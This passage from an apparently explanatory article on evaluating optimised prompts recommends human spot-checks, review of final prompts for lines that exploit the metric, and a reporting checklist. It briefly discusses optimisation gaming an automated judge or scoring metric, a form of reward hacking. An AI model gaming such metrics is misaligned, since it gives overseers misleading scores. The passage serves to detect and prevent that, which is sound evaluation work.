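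Human grading is the best remedy, even if it covers only a small sample. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a set of trusted examples to measure each judge's accuracy and find mistakes the judges share. For an optimised prompt, the sample should include both a random selection of outputs and the highest-scoring ones, where exploits are most likely. The graders shouldn't know which prompt produced which answer. If they find no errors in 45 random outputs, the error rate is below 5% with 90% confidence.

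### Reading the prompt

Someone should compare the final prompt with the starting one, look for lost rules and strange new ones, and delete any lines that exploit the metric. The edited prompt then needs another test, because the effect of an edit can depend on its position. In one of Wahi's suites, four cases timed out because the model kept trying to open files when it had no tools to do so. An instruction not to do this, placed below an emphatic order to read a file, fixed two cases. A more forceful version at the top of the prompt fixed all four. Wahi changed both the wording and the position, so it isn't clear which mattered more, but someone reading the first version would reasonably have thought it solved the problem.

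### What to report

Susnjak points out that a saved DSPy program contains the prompt but not the information needed to interpret it. A useful report would include that information.

| Item | What a reader can check |
|---|---|
| Scoring code, with its parser, default values and feedback text | Whether broken output can earn credit |
| Scores of degenerate policies | How much of the result needed a model |
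| Prevalence in each set and in expected use | Whether the penalties suit the application |
| Number of prompts tried and of validation examples | How large a gain luck could produce |
| Results for every seed and penalty | Whether the reported run was typical |
| Ordinary measures on held-out examples | Which errors the prompt makes |
| Scores from a second judge and from people | Whether the gain depends on one judge |
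| Starting and final prompts | Which rules appeared or disappeared |
| Data splits, model versions, settings and individual predictions | Whether the numbers are right, and how they change under other penalties |

The individual predictions are especially useful because readers can still rescore them if a company changes or withdraws the model and nobody can rerun the experiment.
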